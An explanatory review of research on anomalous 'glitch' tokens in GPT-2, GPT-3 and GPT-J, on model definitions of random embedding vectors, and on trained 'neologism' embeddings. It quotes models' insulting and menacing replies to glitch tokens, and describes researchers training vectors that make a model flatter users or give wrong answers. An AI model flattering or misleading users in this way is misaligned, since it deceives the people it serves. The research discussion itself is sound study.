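Random characters are the most common response partly because Li and colleagues used this label when a token consisted entirely of symbols, and nearly half of GPT-4's glitch tokens did. Refusals may be rare because the prompt already began the answer with "Of course! Here is the repeated string". Rumbelow and Watkins did not start the answer for the model, which left more room for evasions.

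Li and colleagues' 7,895 glitch tokens also include some whose failures have little to do with under-training. Llama 2 miscounted the letters in "Bitmap", a mistake that models often make with ordinary words. GPT-4 refused to repeat a slur, which probably reflects its safety training. The glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the tokens in three collections of chat data, so some of them must be fairly common, and rarity can't explain why those fail.

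### Rival explanations

Some researchers looked for the cause only on the output side. *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens* tested whether GPT-2 can write certain tokens. The simplest way to give a token a high score is for the final vector **h** to point in the same direction as the token's output vector. This doesn't work for " externalTo" in GPT-2 small, because " pione", a fragment of "pioneer", scores higher in that direction.

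The post calls such tokens "hard-to-speak". It calls a token "unspeakable" if no direction would give it the highest score, so the model could never write it at temperature 0. The post's exact counts are unreliable because the author first added a missing term that greatly increased the number of unspeakable tokens, then warned that a bug had changed the conclusions and that fewer tokens were probably unspeakable.

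*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* gives a geometric reason why a token might be unspeakable. Suppose that its output vector **u**₀ lies inside the cloud formed by the others, so that it is a weighted average of them:

**u**₀ = Σ_i a_i **u**_i, where the weights a_i are positive and add up to 1

Its score is then the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores:

**h** · **u**₀ = Σ_i a_i (**h** · **u**_i)

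In a model that calculates its scores this way, some other token always scores at least as high, because an average can't be larger than the largest value in it.

An experiment in the post used 3 million random directions to see which tokens might lie inside the cloud, recording which of GPT-J's embeddings scored highest in each direction. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest, including 85 of the 133 truly weird ones. In a control with random embeddings, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

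But 72 of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, also never won, even though GPT-J can write letters when it spells a word. The experiment also used GPT-J's embeddings, while the model calculates its scores from a separate output table. Tokens close to the centroid would rarely win anyway, so the result mostly confirms that their embeddings are there.

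An output problem also can't explain why text-davinci-003 wrote about curry when asked about "TheNitrome", because a good answer didn't need to contain that token. The model must have failed to identify the token from the input.

GPT-3's answers to related tokens support the same conclusion. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat the Japanese token "龍喚士", it could produce " Dragonbound", which is also on their list. Asked to repeat " Dragonbound", it always wrote "Deity". The model could therefore write the token but not recognise it, unless it had assembled "Dragonbound" from smaller tokens the first time.

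If the embedding carries almost no information, the model may process the request as though the string were missing, which would make "I didn't hear you" a reasonable reply. When one user asked ChatGPT "What is 龍喚士?" and then asked it to repeat the question, it answered "What is?" But a missing string doesn't fully explain the behavior either. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182", plausibly a trace of the counting forum, so the token had probably received a little training.

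Another proposed explanation is *hubness*, the tendency of a few points in a space with many dimensions to be near neighbours of almost everything else. Rumbelow and Watkins found the anomalous tokens among the nearest neighbours of nearly any token they checked, and a reader pointed out that this was a known effect.

The effect follows from the formula for the distance between two points a and b, measured from the centroid:

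|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 a · b

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are nearly at right angles, so the last term is close to zero. Two typical GPT-J tokens, each at a distance of 1 from the centroid, are then about √2, or 1.41, apart. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is almost at the centroid, so it is only about 1 away from each of them. Two typical tokens are closer to each other than that only if the angle between them, measured at the centroid, is less than 60 degrees.

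Hubness therefore explains how researchers found the tokens. The centre of a k-means group is an average, which usually lies closer to the centroid than the group's members do, so a token near the centroid can easily be the nearest one to that centre. But hubness doesn't explain why a model misreads such a token. In GPT-2 XL, many of the anomalous tokens are among the farthest from the centroid, and the model still failed to repeat about half of those in the test.

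The replies also varied at temperature 0. When asked several times to repeat " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta replied "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". Rumbelow and Watkins guess that an uninformative input leaves several continuations almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors can change which one is most probable. Their explanation is plausible because OpenAI's models also gave slightly varying probabilities for ordinary prompts, but no one tested it directly.

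Other replies were consistent. *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp" with "distribute", while text-davinci-002 replaced it with "disperse". Code-davinci-002 often wrote both words. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* used such similarities to match several of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models with their base models. The substitute words therefore depend at least partly on numbers set during the original training, which later training to follow requests did not erase.

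## What do models say about vectors that belong to no token?

Even a barely trained token has its own row in the embedding table, but a researcher can also give a model a vector that matches no row and ask the model to define it. Watkins tried this after finding, in the work on spelling, that moving a word's embedding away from the direction for its first letter could make GPT-J name the wrong letter. Watkins wanted to know whether the word kept its meaning. After a small shift, GPT-J still defined " hatred" as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility. After a large one, it wrote about a person who belongs to a group. Shifts in random directions had the same effect, as Watkins describes in *Mapping the semantic void* (2023).

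### Definitions of random points

To map the effect, Watkins created non-token vectors at chosen distances from the centroid:

**v** = **c** + r**u**

Here **c** is the centroid, **u** is a random vector of length 1, and r is the distance from the centroid. Watkins put **v** in place of a word's embedding in the phrase "A typical definition of '...' would be '" and let GPT-J continue. The main survey covered 112 distances, with 100 random directions at each. Over 95% of GPT-J's real token embeddings are at a distance between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid.

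| Distance from the centroid | What GPT-J's definitions were about |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | Membership of a group |
| About 1 | Mostly membership, with some about power, abilities and states of being |
| 1.2 to 2.4 | Also religious groups, royalty, holes, animals and, later, plants |
| 5 to 10 | The greatest variety, including many small, round, flat or pointed things |
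| Above 500 | Almost entirely membership again |

Watkins also sampled 1,000 points at distances typical of real tokens. *1000 random noken definitions* ("noken" is short for non-token) classes 62.9% of the resulting definitions as being about membership. Another 31% were about being able to do something, making something or being in some state. Definitions as specific as those of real words almost never appeared.

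Real words kept their meaning over a wide range of distances from the centroid when Watkins left their direction unchanged. In *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), Watkins moved the embedding of " broccoli" along a straight line through the centroid. GPT-J described a vegetable or plant at every tested distance from about 0.53 to 145. Closer in and farther out, it wrote about members of groups. Meaning was much more sensitive to direction. When Watkins changed only the direction, almost no trace of a word's meaning remained once the vector was more than 1 away from the original.

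Some definitions near the inner boundary combined the word with the group theme. At a distance of 0.50, " Laos" was defined as someone outside the Lao People's Revolutionary Party, and at 0.48, " London" was defined as a member of the royal family. But a definition for " broccoli" also mentioned the British royal family, at 0.51, so the connection with London may be a coincidence.

Watkins also moved in small steps from one word's vector to another's. The definition usually changed abruptly about halfway. Between " radio" and " laundry", GPT-J's definition changed from a broadcast station to a place where people buy or sell things, and then to a place where clothes are washed. The definitions rarely blended the two words, although GPT-J defined one point between " purple" and " trumpet" as a trumpet-shaped flower that was usually red or purple.

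### Other models and the empty string

*What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) extends the experiment to fifteen more base models: two sizes of GPT-2, seven of Pythia, four versions of OpenLLaMA, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. Watkins sampled 50 points at each of several distances. Membership was again the most common theme. Holes, small round things and pieces of wood or metal also came up repeatedly. Eight of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, defined at least one vector as someone outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

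GPT-2 and the three biggest Pythia models broke this pattern at large distances, producing nonsense instead of returning to group membership. Distances are also hard to compare across models, because the average token is 3.39 from the centroid in the smallest GPT-2 but only 0.17 in Mistral. A distance of 1 is therefore well inside the cloud of tokens in that GPT-2 model but far outside it in Mistral.

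The most informative result came from a prompt with no artificial vector. Watkins left the quotation marks empty, so the prompt read "A typical definition of '' would be '", and GPT-J answered "a person who is a member of a group". The later post lists answers from thirteen of the sixteen models, of which seven describe a member of something and six describe a non-member. The base version of GPT-4 answered "a person who is not a member of the clergy".

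### Is it the geometry?

Watkins first noticed that GPT-J's token embeddings lie in two thin shells, one about 2 from the origin (the point where every number is zero) and the other about 1 from the centroid. Readers of *Mapping the semantic void*, including Dmitry Vaintrob and leogao, pointed out that a single random cloud would look the same. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all points in such a cloud are about equally far from its centre. GPT-J's centroid is 1.72 from the origin, and most directions are nearly at right angles to it, so a point 1 away from the centroid should be about

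√(1.72² + 1²) ≈ 1.99

from the origin. Watkins accepted that the shells need no special explanation.

Geometry also helps explain why random points seldom have specific meanings. A random point at a distance of 1 from the centroid is about 1.41 from almost every typical token, and a word's meaning had mostly disappeared at that distance. A random vector can still influence a simpler choice, as Kim and Lee's artificial nouns did with the choice between "a" and "an". But geometry can't explain why a model that gets an unfamiliar vector writes about members of groups rather than, say, kinds of weather.

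### Is it normalisation?

Before each layer works on a vector, GPT-J rescales it to a standard size. This step, *layer normalisation*, subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and divides by their spread, so doubling every number makes practically no difference to the result. The layer then adds its own output to the original vector. In simplified form, the vector **h** changes as follows:

**h** ← **h** + f(norm(**h**))

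Joseph Miller, another reader, suggested early on that this step was crucial. It accounts for some of what Watkins saw. Measured from the origin, the angle between the centroid and a random point at distance 1 from it is about 30 degrees. The angle is about 71 degrees at distance 5, 80 at 10, and 89 at 100. Most of the change in direction happens before distance 10, which is also where the definitions become more varied. Beyond that, the vector mainly gets longer.

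Length can matter even though the layers rescale their input. Each layer adds an output of limited size to **h**, so if **h** is enormous, the addition hardly changes it. jacob_drori, a reader of *Mapping the semantic void II*, suggested how this could lead to a generic definition. An early layer may mark the position as "the word being defined", and a later layer may use that mark to locate the word. If the embedding were huge, the mark would be negligible by comparison and the later layer couldn't detect it. This explanation fits the finding that " broccoli" and several other words lost their meaning at distances between about 120 and 230, but jacob_drori hadn't tested it.

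The same explanation works less well near the centroid, which is 1.72 from the origin. The vector there isn't tiny, and adding a mark to it should be no harder than adding one to an ordinary word's vector. A simpler possibility is that an average of all the tokens contains too little information about any one of them.

Watkins argues that the empty string rules out a central role for normalisation, because that prompt contains only ordinary tokens. The prompt does show that a model can write about group membership without receiving a vector of unusual size. But normalisation could still explain why a very distant vector has the same effect as an empty space.

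### Is it a default definition?

If the word adds no information, the model has to continue the sentence using only the rest of the prompt. Many dictionary definitions begin "a person who" or "a small, round", so these are reasonable guesses for an unknown word. This explanation predicts the empty-string result.

When Watkins changed the prompt to "According to the dictionary, '...' means", about 90% of the definitions at a distance of 0.1 were "'to be' or 'to become'", and none were about groups. The word "definition" seems to call for a noun and "means" for a verb. If the area around the centroid stood for group membership, changing the prompt shouldn't have made so much difference. Farther out, the two prompts gave more similar results.

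Watkins ran many of the tests at temperature 0, where a model always outputs the most probable next token. This can make a slight tendency look like a strong one. Even if "person" is only slightly more probable than "thing", every definition will start with "a person". One reader suggested that the religious groups appear for the same reason, because few phrases commonly follow "a member of the Church of". Watkins gave GPT-4's base model a definition that broke off after "Church" and sampled at temperature 0.5. Over 30% of the continuations named the Latter-day Saints, and nearly all the others named the Church of England.

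Training text probably determines what a model defaults to. Cosmo-1b, a model trained mostly on text written by other models, defined the empty string as "the set of all functions from X to Y". GPT-J and the Pythia models trained on largely the same collection of text, so they don't provide independent evidence of a universal default. Models also tend towards particular subjects when the prompt doesn't specify one. *What LLMs Think When You Don’t Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS responded to minimal, neutral prompts with programming content 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time.

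A default could also explain some of GPT-3's definitions more simply. The model defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture" and "inventoryQuantity" as a small, usually round ornament. These definitions resemble GPT-J's, which Watkins took as a hint that the tokens lie at unusual distances from GPT-3's centroid. But a token that gives the model almost no information could produce a default definition wherever it lies.

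The default explanation is weakest at distances of 5 to 10, where GPT-J wrote highly specific definitions, such as one about soft fur from the European hedgehog. A single default can't produce that much variety, so random vectors at these distances must affect the output somehow, even though nobody gave them a meaning.

### Did Watkins find patterns by looking for them?

Watkins chose the keywords for each theme after reading the definitions, which makes it easy to see themes in a large and varied collection. The categories also overlap, and any definition containing "member" counted towards group membership, even if it described people who are not members. The first post refers to 6,000 definitions, although 100 at each of 112 distances makes 11,200.

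The full list of 1,000 definitions repeats a few sentences dozens of times, so selective reading can't explain the membership theme. The program cut the definitions short, though, so some that look identical may have had different endings. The evidence for the themes of holes and small round things is weaker. When Watkins sampled from GPT-4 with an empty string at a temperature of 0.33, usually only a handful of definitions in each batch of 100 were relevant. Comparing the outputs with a real dictionary would show whether these themes are unusually common.

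Watkins tentatively described the themes as a primitive *ontology*, a basic scheme for dividing up the world, but said they had no explanation for it. The prompt experiments make this interpretation doubtful, because much of what is in the definitions seems to come from how dictionary entries usually sound.

### Vectors trained to have a meaning

A vector outside the vocabulary can be trained rather than random. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed adding a new word to a model by training only that word's embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, and then asked the model what the new words meant.

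The researchers trained seven new words, each for a different way of answering, such as flattering the user or replying in one sentence. Each word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate" or "single". The researchers added a request such as "Give me a ~short answer" to 700 questions and adjusted the embedding to make answers of the intended kind more probable. The model received only the vector, never the name "~short" as text or a definition of the word.

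To find out what the model could report, the researchers asked for synonyms and put twelve questions to it about each word. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the replies to the questions into one instruction. The researchers then replaced the new word with this instruction, or with a synonym, and measured

share of the gap closed = (score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

The ordinary score comes from the model's usual answers and the training score from the examples. A result of 100% means the answers showed a trait, such as brevity or flattery, as strongly as the examples did.

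| Intended behaviour | Trained word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words on average. This is good evidence that a model can put part of a trained vector's meaning into words. But the test only measures whether a description causes the behaviour, and an inaccurate description can do that too. For example, the description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. This produces wrong answers, but the training examples were ordinary answers with factual errors. Gemini may also have inferred the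 behaviour from the replies themselves, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect it did with "like".

The synonyms were much less reliable, and many seem to come from the starting word. The embedding of the word that meant using "like" often had started as "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone" and "single" as synonyms. For the word that meant wrong answers, it gave "small" and "tiny".

Some of the suggested synonyms seemed odd but still had the intended effect. Gemma's description of the word for one-sentence answers gave it a made-up etymology, Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Another suggested synonym, "record", made almost no difference, so the strangeness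 of the request alone doesn't explain the effect.

Training often made the new embeddings unusually long, but the words still worked when a penalty kept the length near 1. A vector can therefore have a consistent effect at an ordinary or an unusual length if training has found a suitable direction. Watkins's random vectors had no such training, so their vague definitions don't show that the space between tokens is meaningless.

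In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) got more sensible synonyms from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Their word for short answers, which started as "general", cut the average answer from 303 words to 53, and the model's synonyms for it included "brief" and "succinct". When they asked about a word for child-friendly answers, the model sometimes produced made-up words, including "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to produce the new word, which the model had never been trained to output.

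Other trained vectors work only in the setting where the model learned them. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers trained vectors to help a model find objects in images. The vectors improved its detections, but when the researchers asked the model to describe them, it usually named the token the vectors had started from, a space.

Models can also learn to write a new word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains an output vector along with the embedding and teaches the word through questions about its meaning. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model learned separate embeddings for "wug" and "wugs". It correctly continued "three hungry" with "wugs" in a sentence about feeding one wug yesterday and three today.

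## Why did some models answer strange tokens with insults and menace?

When Watkins gave GPT-J vectors that belonged to no token, the model mostly wrote bland definitions about members of groups. In early 2023, some barely trained tokens drew more dramatic replies from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, including insults, ominous remarks and stories about demons. In *‘ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), Watkins recalls colleagues gathering around the screen after one such reply. The explanations that came to mind included a prank, a joke hidden by the developers and the beginnings of sentience.

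A lack of training on these tokens explains why a model misreads them, but not why only some misreadings lead to insults. Text-davinci-003, for example, responded to "TheNitrome" by writing about curry.

### Insults, evasions and boasts

The insults came from the GPT-3 model davinci-instruct-beta. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* lists the model's replies when it was asked to repeat a token. For "StreamerBot" it wrote "You're a jerk", and for a token made of question marks and hyphens, "You're a fucking idiot". Other replies were more ominous than rude. For " externalTo" it wrote "They're not going to be happy about this", and for "MpServer", "We are not amused."

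Many more replies were evasions, some of which look like text from a particular setting. "You are not allowed to post comments" could come from a website, and one reply repeated the standard announcement for a test of the American emergency broadcast system. Others read like scenes from a story, with tags such as "you say" and "the computer said" after the dialogue.

The replies varied. "StreamerBot" often led to "I don't know what you're talking about" instead of the insult, even at temperature 0. The researchers published examples rather than counts, so nobody knows what share of the many thousands of replies was insulting.

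Rumbelow and Watkins sent the same requests to GPT-2 and GPT-J. These models mostly produced duller evasions, including many grovelling apologies. But GPT-2 XL occasionally wrote boasts such as "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world", sometimes repeating the sentence several times. One reply began "I am the Lord your God" and went on to give the biblical commandments. In others, the speaker claimed to be a dragon or denied being a demon.

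GPT-2 XL is a base model, so training to follow requests can't have caused these boasts. At least one of them is a passage that probably appeared many times in its training data. The researchers don't report how often ordinary words or random strings led to similar boasts when used in the same requests, so the strange tokens may not have caused the boasts either.

### The " petertodd" experiments

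The token " petertodd" matches a real name, but the outputs concern only the token and are not evidence about anyone with that name.

Watkins had been politely asking davinci-instruct-beta to repeat tokens. On a whim, Watkins added "immediately!" to the end of a request, and the next token to test happened to be " petertodd". The model spelled out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!", with a hyphen between every letter. At temperature 0, it gave this reply about half the time and otherwise wrote a long row of *n*s. The new wording produced nothing noteworthy with any other glitch token.

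In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (2023), Watkins moved from single replies to running one prompt 250 times on davinci-instruct-beta, at a temperature of 0.7. The prompt described a conversation with a helpful and friendly AI assistant, in which the user asked which biblical character was most closely related to " petertodd". It also supplied the start of the assistant's answer, so the model only had to add a name. The model answered "Satan" 75 times, "The Devil" 15 times and "Lucifer" 11 times, so it named the same figure in 101 runs, or 40%.

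Watkins repeated the question for other stories and traditions, and with text-davinci-003, a later instruction-tuned model. The table shows the most common answers and, for the earlier model, how many of the 250 runs produced each one.

| Source of the character | davinci-instruct-beta | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan (75), Judas Iscariot (22) | Melchizedek |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort (89), Albus Dumbledore (25) | Severus Snape |
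| Shakespeare | Iago (78), Macbeth (20) | Prospero |
| Star Wars | Darth Sidious (93), Jar Jar Binks (40) | C-3PO |
| Star Trek | Q (131), the Borg (11) | Data |
| The Simpsons | Mr Burns (47), Ned Flanders and Nelson Muntz (28 each) | Comic Book Guy |
| Tarot cards | The Tower (142), the Devil (35) | The Hermit |

The earlier model usually chose a villain, but the exceptions suggest that fame also played a part. For Hindu deities, its three most common answers were the three best-known gods, Shiva, Vishnu and Brahma, who together made up 147 of the 250 answers. For Greek mythology, it most often chose Prometheus, who stole fire to help humanity.

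The post reports no control for these questions, such as putting an ordinary name, an invented name or another glitch token in the same prompt to see how often the model says "Satan" anyway. Without a control, nobody can tell how many of the 75 answers were due to " petertodd".

Fame alone probably does not explain these answers, however. If the model had named the best-known character in each story, it should often have answered Jesus, Moses, Harry Potter or Luke Skywalker, but Watkins lists none of them. The model could still generally associate strange strings with villains, which only a control with other strange strings could rule out.

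### From villain to goddess

Text-davinci-003 responded to the token very differently. When Watkins asked it for a poem about " petertodd", it usually announced a poem about something else. In 2,000 runs at a temperature of 0.7, 1,042 poems (52%) mentioned " Leilan", 488 mentioned " Pyrrha", 485 mentioned " Skydragon" and 168 mentioned " Tsukuyomi". Some poems mentioned more than one of these names. Only 12 mentioned " petertodd". The post gives this as 6%, and *‘ petertodd’’s last stand* repeats the figure, but 12 of 2,000 is 0.6%.

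The poems were mostly bland praise of courage, wisdom and beauty, and many described Leilan as a moon goddess. In the game Puzzle & Dragons, Leilan carries flaming swords and has nothing to do with the moon. Watkins had three models complete the phrase "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times each:

| Model | Answers with "goddess" | Answers that refer to Mesopotamia |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (the base model) | 43% | 6% |
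| davinci-instruct-beta | 67% | 1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 93% | 87% |

Tell Leilan is an archaeological site in Syria, and Watkins suggests that the model's training text mentioned it near the names of ancient goddesses such as Ishtar. This would explain the references to Mesopotamia, which the game doesn't explain. But the word "archetype" also encourages answers drawn from mythology, and Watkins doesn't report how the models responded to other names in the same phrase.

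Just before OpenAI withdrew the models, Watkins studied the substitution more systematically. He combined 96 phrasings of the request with 48 kinds of text, such as a psalm, a joke or a warning, to make 4,608 prompts. For each prompt, he recorded the five names text-davinci-003 was most likely to begin with and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" each averaged 0.22, and " Pyrrha" averaged 0.11. These averages are somewhat too high because the rescaling leaves out every name below the top five.

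The request strongly affected which name the model wrote about. *‘ petertodd’’s last stand* gives typical cases: a beautiful psalm was about Leilan, a futuristic blurb was about Skydragon, and a warning written to help "evil plans for world domination" was about Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics. When given made-up names, text-davinci-003 did write about them. It tended to praise courage if the name sounded male, beauty if it sounded female, and mystery if it sounded like neither. Watkins tried this only casually, but the results suggest that the blandness came from how the model usually wrote poems and that only the change of subject was specific to the token.

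### The tests that had controls

Watkins noticed that text-davinci-003 often associated " petertodd" with artificial intelligence, and tested this association with two control strings. "Petertogg" is an invented name, so the model received it as several ordinary tokens. " gmaxwell" is another glitch token from similar online sources.

| Question to text-davinci-003 | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
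|---|---|---|---|
| What do you get when you cross it with language? | About 35% mention AI | About 4% | 6% |
| What if it steered human civilisation? | Almost 60% | About 4% | About 4% |
| Say something reassuring about it | About 15% | None | None |

Almost a quarter of the answers about steering civilisation also mentioned Ultron, and none of the control answers did. Most of the post's tests used 250 runs, too many for chance to plausibly explain differences this large. These results, the best in the post, show that the token itself changed what text-davinci-003 wrote, since the rest of the question was the same.

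These results don't show that the association was unique to " petertodd". When Watkins asked the same model what technology it would associate with " Leilan", 62% of the answers mentioned AI. That figure isn't comparable because the question asks about technology, but other glitch tokens might also have scored highly on the original questions. Watkins also doesn't report asking those questions with the name left out. If the model couldn't read the token, it might have treated "cross with language" as a question about itself, and omitting the name would have tested whether this was enough to produce the association.

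Watkins considered this possibility for ChatGPT, which had written a poem that seemed to be about itself, and rejected it after running a control. But that case involved a different model and request, so it doesn't rule out the possibility for text-davinci-003.

### How the wording changed the answers

Small changes in the question could determine whether the answer was menacing. When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta "What can you tell me about the string ' petertodd'?", it wrote as though the string were "neutron", "nanometre", "midnight" or "nebulous". Many of the words began with *n*, but they had no common theme. When the question began "So what's the deal with" instead, the most common substitutes were "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" and "neoliberalism". People tend to ask what the deal is with things that annoy them, so this wording may make a complaint more likely.

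Some of the substitutes also resemble one another more in spelling than in meaning. The list for the second question includes "antidote" and "enthusiast", which aren't hostile but share letters with "antagonist". "Nihilist" and "nefarious" fit the preference for *n*, as does "nothing" in the reply about the world of madness. One untested possibility is that the model made a vague guess at the word's letters, and the question made the nastier matching words more likely.

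Other prompts did much more to create a character. Watkins set up interviews with " petertodd", described as "the deity" or "the entity". One prompt introduced a "linguistic entity" that had surfaced inside an AI model, and attributed to it arrogant lines from earlier outputs. Watkins comments that this made the arrogant reply "not that surprising".

The most extreme outputs began with the question of what " petertodd" would be if it were an astronomical object. The base model's answer happened to include the phrase "a self-modifying loop". Watkins added that part of the answer to the prompt and ran it again, and the model wrote about a malevolent being that wanted to drive the reader mad. The prompt now contained strange text that the model had written and Watkins had selected, so the next output was likely to be strange too.

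Stories gave mixed results. Davinci-instruct-beta continued "This is the tale of petertodd and" with a plan to rule or destroy the world, or something similar, in almost 20% of 250 runs. The base model produced many similar stories, but at temperature 0 it had " petertodd" saving the world. Folktales usually need a conflict, so we should expect some violence whatever the name. But Watkins found that the base model's animal stories about " Leilan" were gentler and often involved a girl nursing an injured animal, so the story format doesn't seem to explain all of the violence, although he gives no counts for this comparison.

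### Did the token happen to resemble a villain?

Watkins hypothesizes that the token's embedding happened to lie close to a direction that GPT-3 used for hostile or destructive characters. Earlier in 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues had steered GPT-2 XL by adding a vector made from a word such as "anger" or "wedding" to the model's internal numbers, which made anger or weddings appear in text on other subjects. An embedding that pointed in a similar direction to "antagonist" might steer GPT-3 in the same way.

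This would explain why davinci-instruct-beta chose villains across so many different stories, and why different tokens had different themes. According to a discussion of Rumbelow and Watkins's work, the token " attRot", a variable name from a space-flight game, led to associations with gods and mythology.

In February 2023, ChatGPT stopped behaving strangely and began to write harmless verse about " petertodd". Watkins first thought that OpenAI had fixed the problem deliberately, but later concluded that it had probably switched to a model with a different tokenizer, which splits the string into several common pieces. The odd behaviour disappeared although the letters stayed the same, which is also consistent with the single token being responsible. However, OpenAI changed the model at the same time, so the effect of the tokenizer can't be separated from that of the new model.

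The hypothesis doesn't easily explain "neutron" and "midnight". It also can't mean that any meaningless vector makes a model write about villains, because GPT-J mostly wrote definitions about groups when Watkins gave it random vectors. A chance resemblance is still plausible, because the researchers had 133 strange tokens to choose from and only one needed to have such a resemblance.

Watkins also suggests that GPT-3 had learned two ancient archetypes, a trickster and a mother goddess, and that " petertodd" and " Leilan" pointed to them. Watkins calls this idea "admittedly vague". Comparing the tokens' embeddings with those of words such as "villain" and "goddess" would be a first test, but OpenAI never released GPT-3's embeddings. According to *‘ petertodd’’s last stand*, GPT-2 and GPT-J don't show the effects reliably enough to be tested instead.

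### Did the model pick up the tone of its training text?

A token that occurs only a few times in training can take on the character of those passages, as " TheNitromeFan" may have done when ChatGPT read it as "182". GPT-3 had evidently learned something about " petertodd" too, since many of its outputs mentioned cryptocurrency, a subject the string is connected with online. If some of the passages containing " petertodd" were hostile, the token might have picked up their tone.

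The answers about AI are hard to explain this way. The token " gmaxwell" comes from similar sources and also led text-davinci-003 to write about cryptocurrency and technology, but rarely about AI and never about Ultron. The villain questions would be a fairer test of tone, but Watkins doesn't report trying them with " gmaxwell". OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training text, so nobody outside the company can look up the passages that contained either token.

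A weaker version of the explanation appeals to hostile text in general. *The ‘petertodd’ phenomenon* points out that GPT-3 must have trained on a great deal of trolling. This would explain how the model could write insults and sinister speeches so fluently, but not why it answered with them rather than with recipes or sports reports, which it had also trained on.

### Did instruction tuning cause it?

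Developers train assistants to refuse some requests and to apologise when they can't help. Davinci-instruct-beta may have answered "I can't say that" because it had learned to respond that way to requests it couldn't carry out. This training explains evasions and apologies much better than it explains insults, which developers are unlikely to have rewarded. GPT-2 XL, which had no such training, also apologised, so even the evasions don't require instruction tuning.

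Instruction tuning can make an odd reply much more consistent. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* reports that the base model code-davinci-002, when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", was about equally likely to begin "disperse" (32%) or "distribute" (33%). Of the instruction-tuned models built from it, text-davinci-002 began "disperse" with a probability of 99.99%, and text-davinci-003 began "distribute" with a probability of 99.8%. In each case, the later training seems to have made one of the base model's two likely replies nearly certain.

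The same comparison undermines one of Watkins's conclusions. At temperature 0, the base model davinci and davinci-instruct-beta described " petertodd" as the archetype of an anti-hero, while text-davinci-003 described it as a hero. Watkins argues that training on human feedback reversed the character. But text-davinci-003 was built from code-davinci-002, not from davinci, and the two base models may have treated the token differently before that training. A proper test would compare text-davinci-003 with code-davinci-002.

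The origin of davinci-instruct-beta, the model that produced the insults, is even less clear. It began its reply to the " SolidGoldMagikarp" request with an "e" 23% of the time, but none of the five base models tested gave that letter a probability above 0.1%. So nobody can separate what davinci-instruct-beta learned in its original training from what it learned later.

### How selection shaped the story

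The researchers chose what to study and publish in several stages. Of a few hundred problematic tokens, they focused on those that made ChatGPT stall or substitute words, or that led davinci-instruct-beta to write something "insulting, sinister or bizarre". They tried twelve versions of the request with each token, and rarely repeated any version more than 15 times. Even so, 133 tokens and twelve versions make almost 1,600 prompts, and among that many strange replies, a few are likely to sound like threats.

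Readers then saw the most memorable examples, often as screenshots. An insult is easier to remember than "I don't know what you're talking about", and people had little reason to share dull replies online.

Selection can't explain the counted results, such as 75 answers of "Satan" in 250 runs, or the difference between 35% and 4% in the question about language. Watkins also published 400 unselected poems for anyone who doubted how dark they were. Selection could still have affected which questions Watkins counted. Watkins asked the questions about characters after noticing that the token often turned into an antagonist, and the post doesn't describe a plan fixed in advance.

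Watkins acknowledges that interpreting " Leilan" risks *pareidolia*, or seeing meaningful patterns in noise. In the last weeks of access to GPT-3, Watkins generated more than 6,000 pages of interviews with the character. GPT-4 played a sympathetic interviewer, and the prompt told GPT-3 that " Leilan" was an archetype that had emerged from a language model. GPT-3 would probably have played a wise goddess under almost any name after such an introduction. Watkins ran the same program with GPT-3.5 models, which split the name into several tokens, and found that the character "noticeably disintegrated". But those models differed from GPT-3 in other ways, and no interview with GPT-3 used an invented name for comparison.

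Other people had mixed success reproducing the insults. One reader got the substituted words and the stalled replies, but not the insults, the religious themes or the ominous remarks. That reader was using ChatGPT, while the insults came from davinci-instruct-beta, so the failure shows that the effect didn't carry over to ChatGPT, not that the reports were false. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, did reproduce the "idiot" reply on YouTube.

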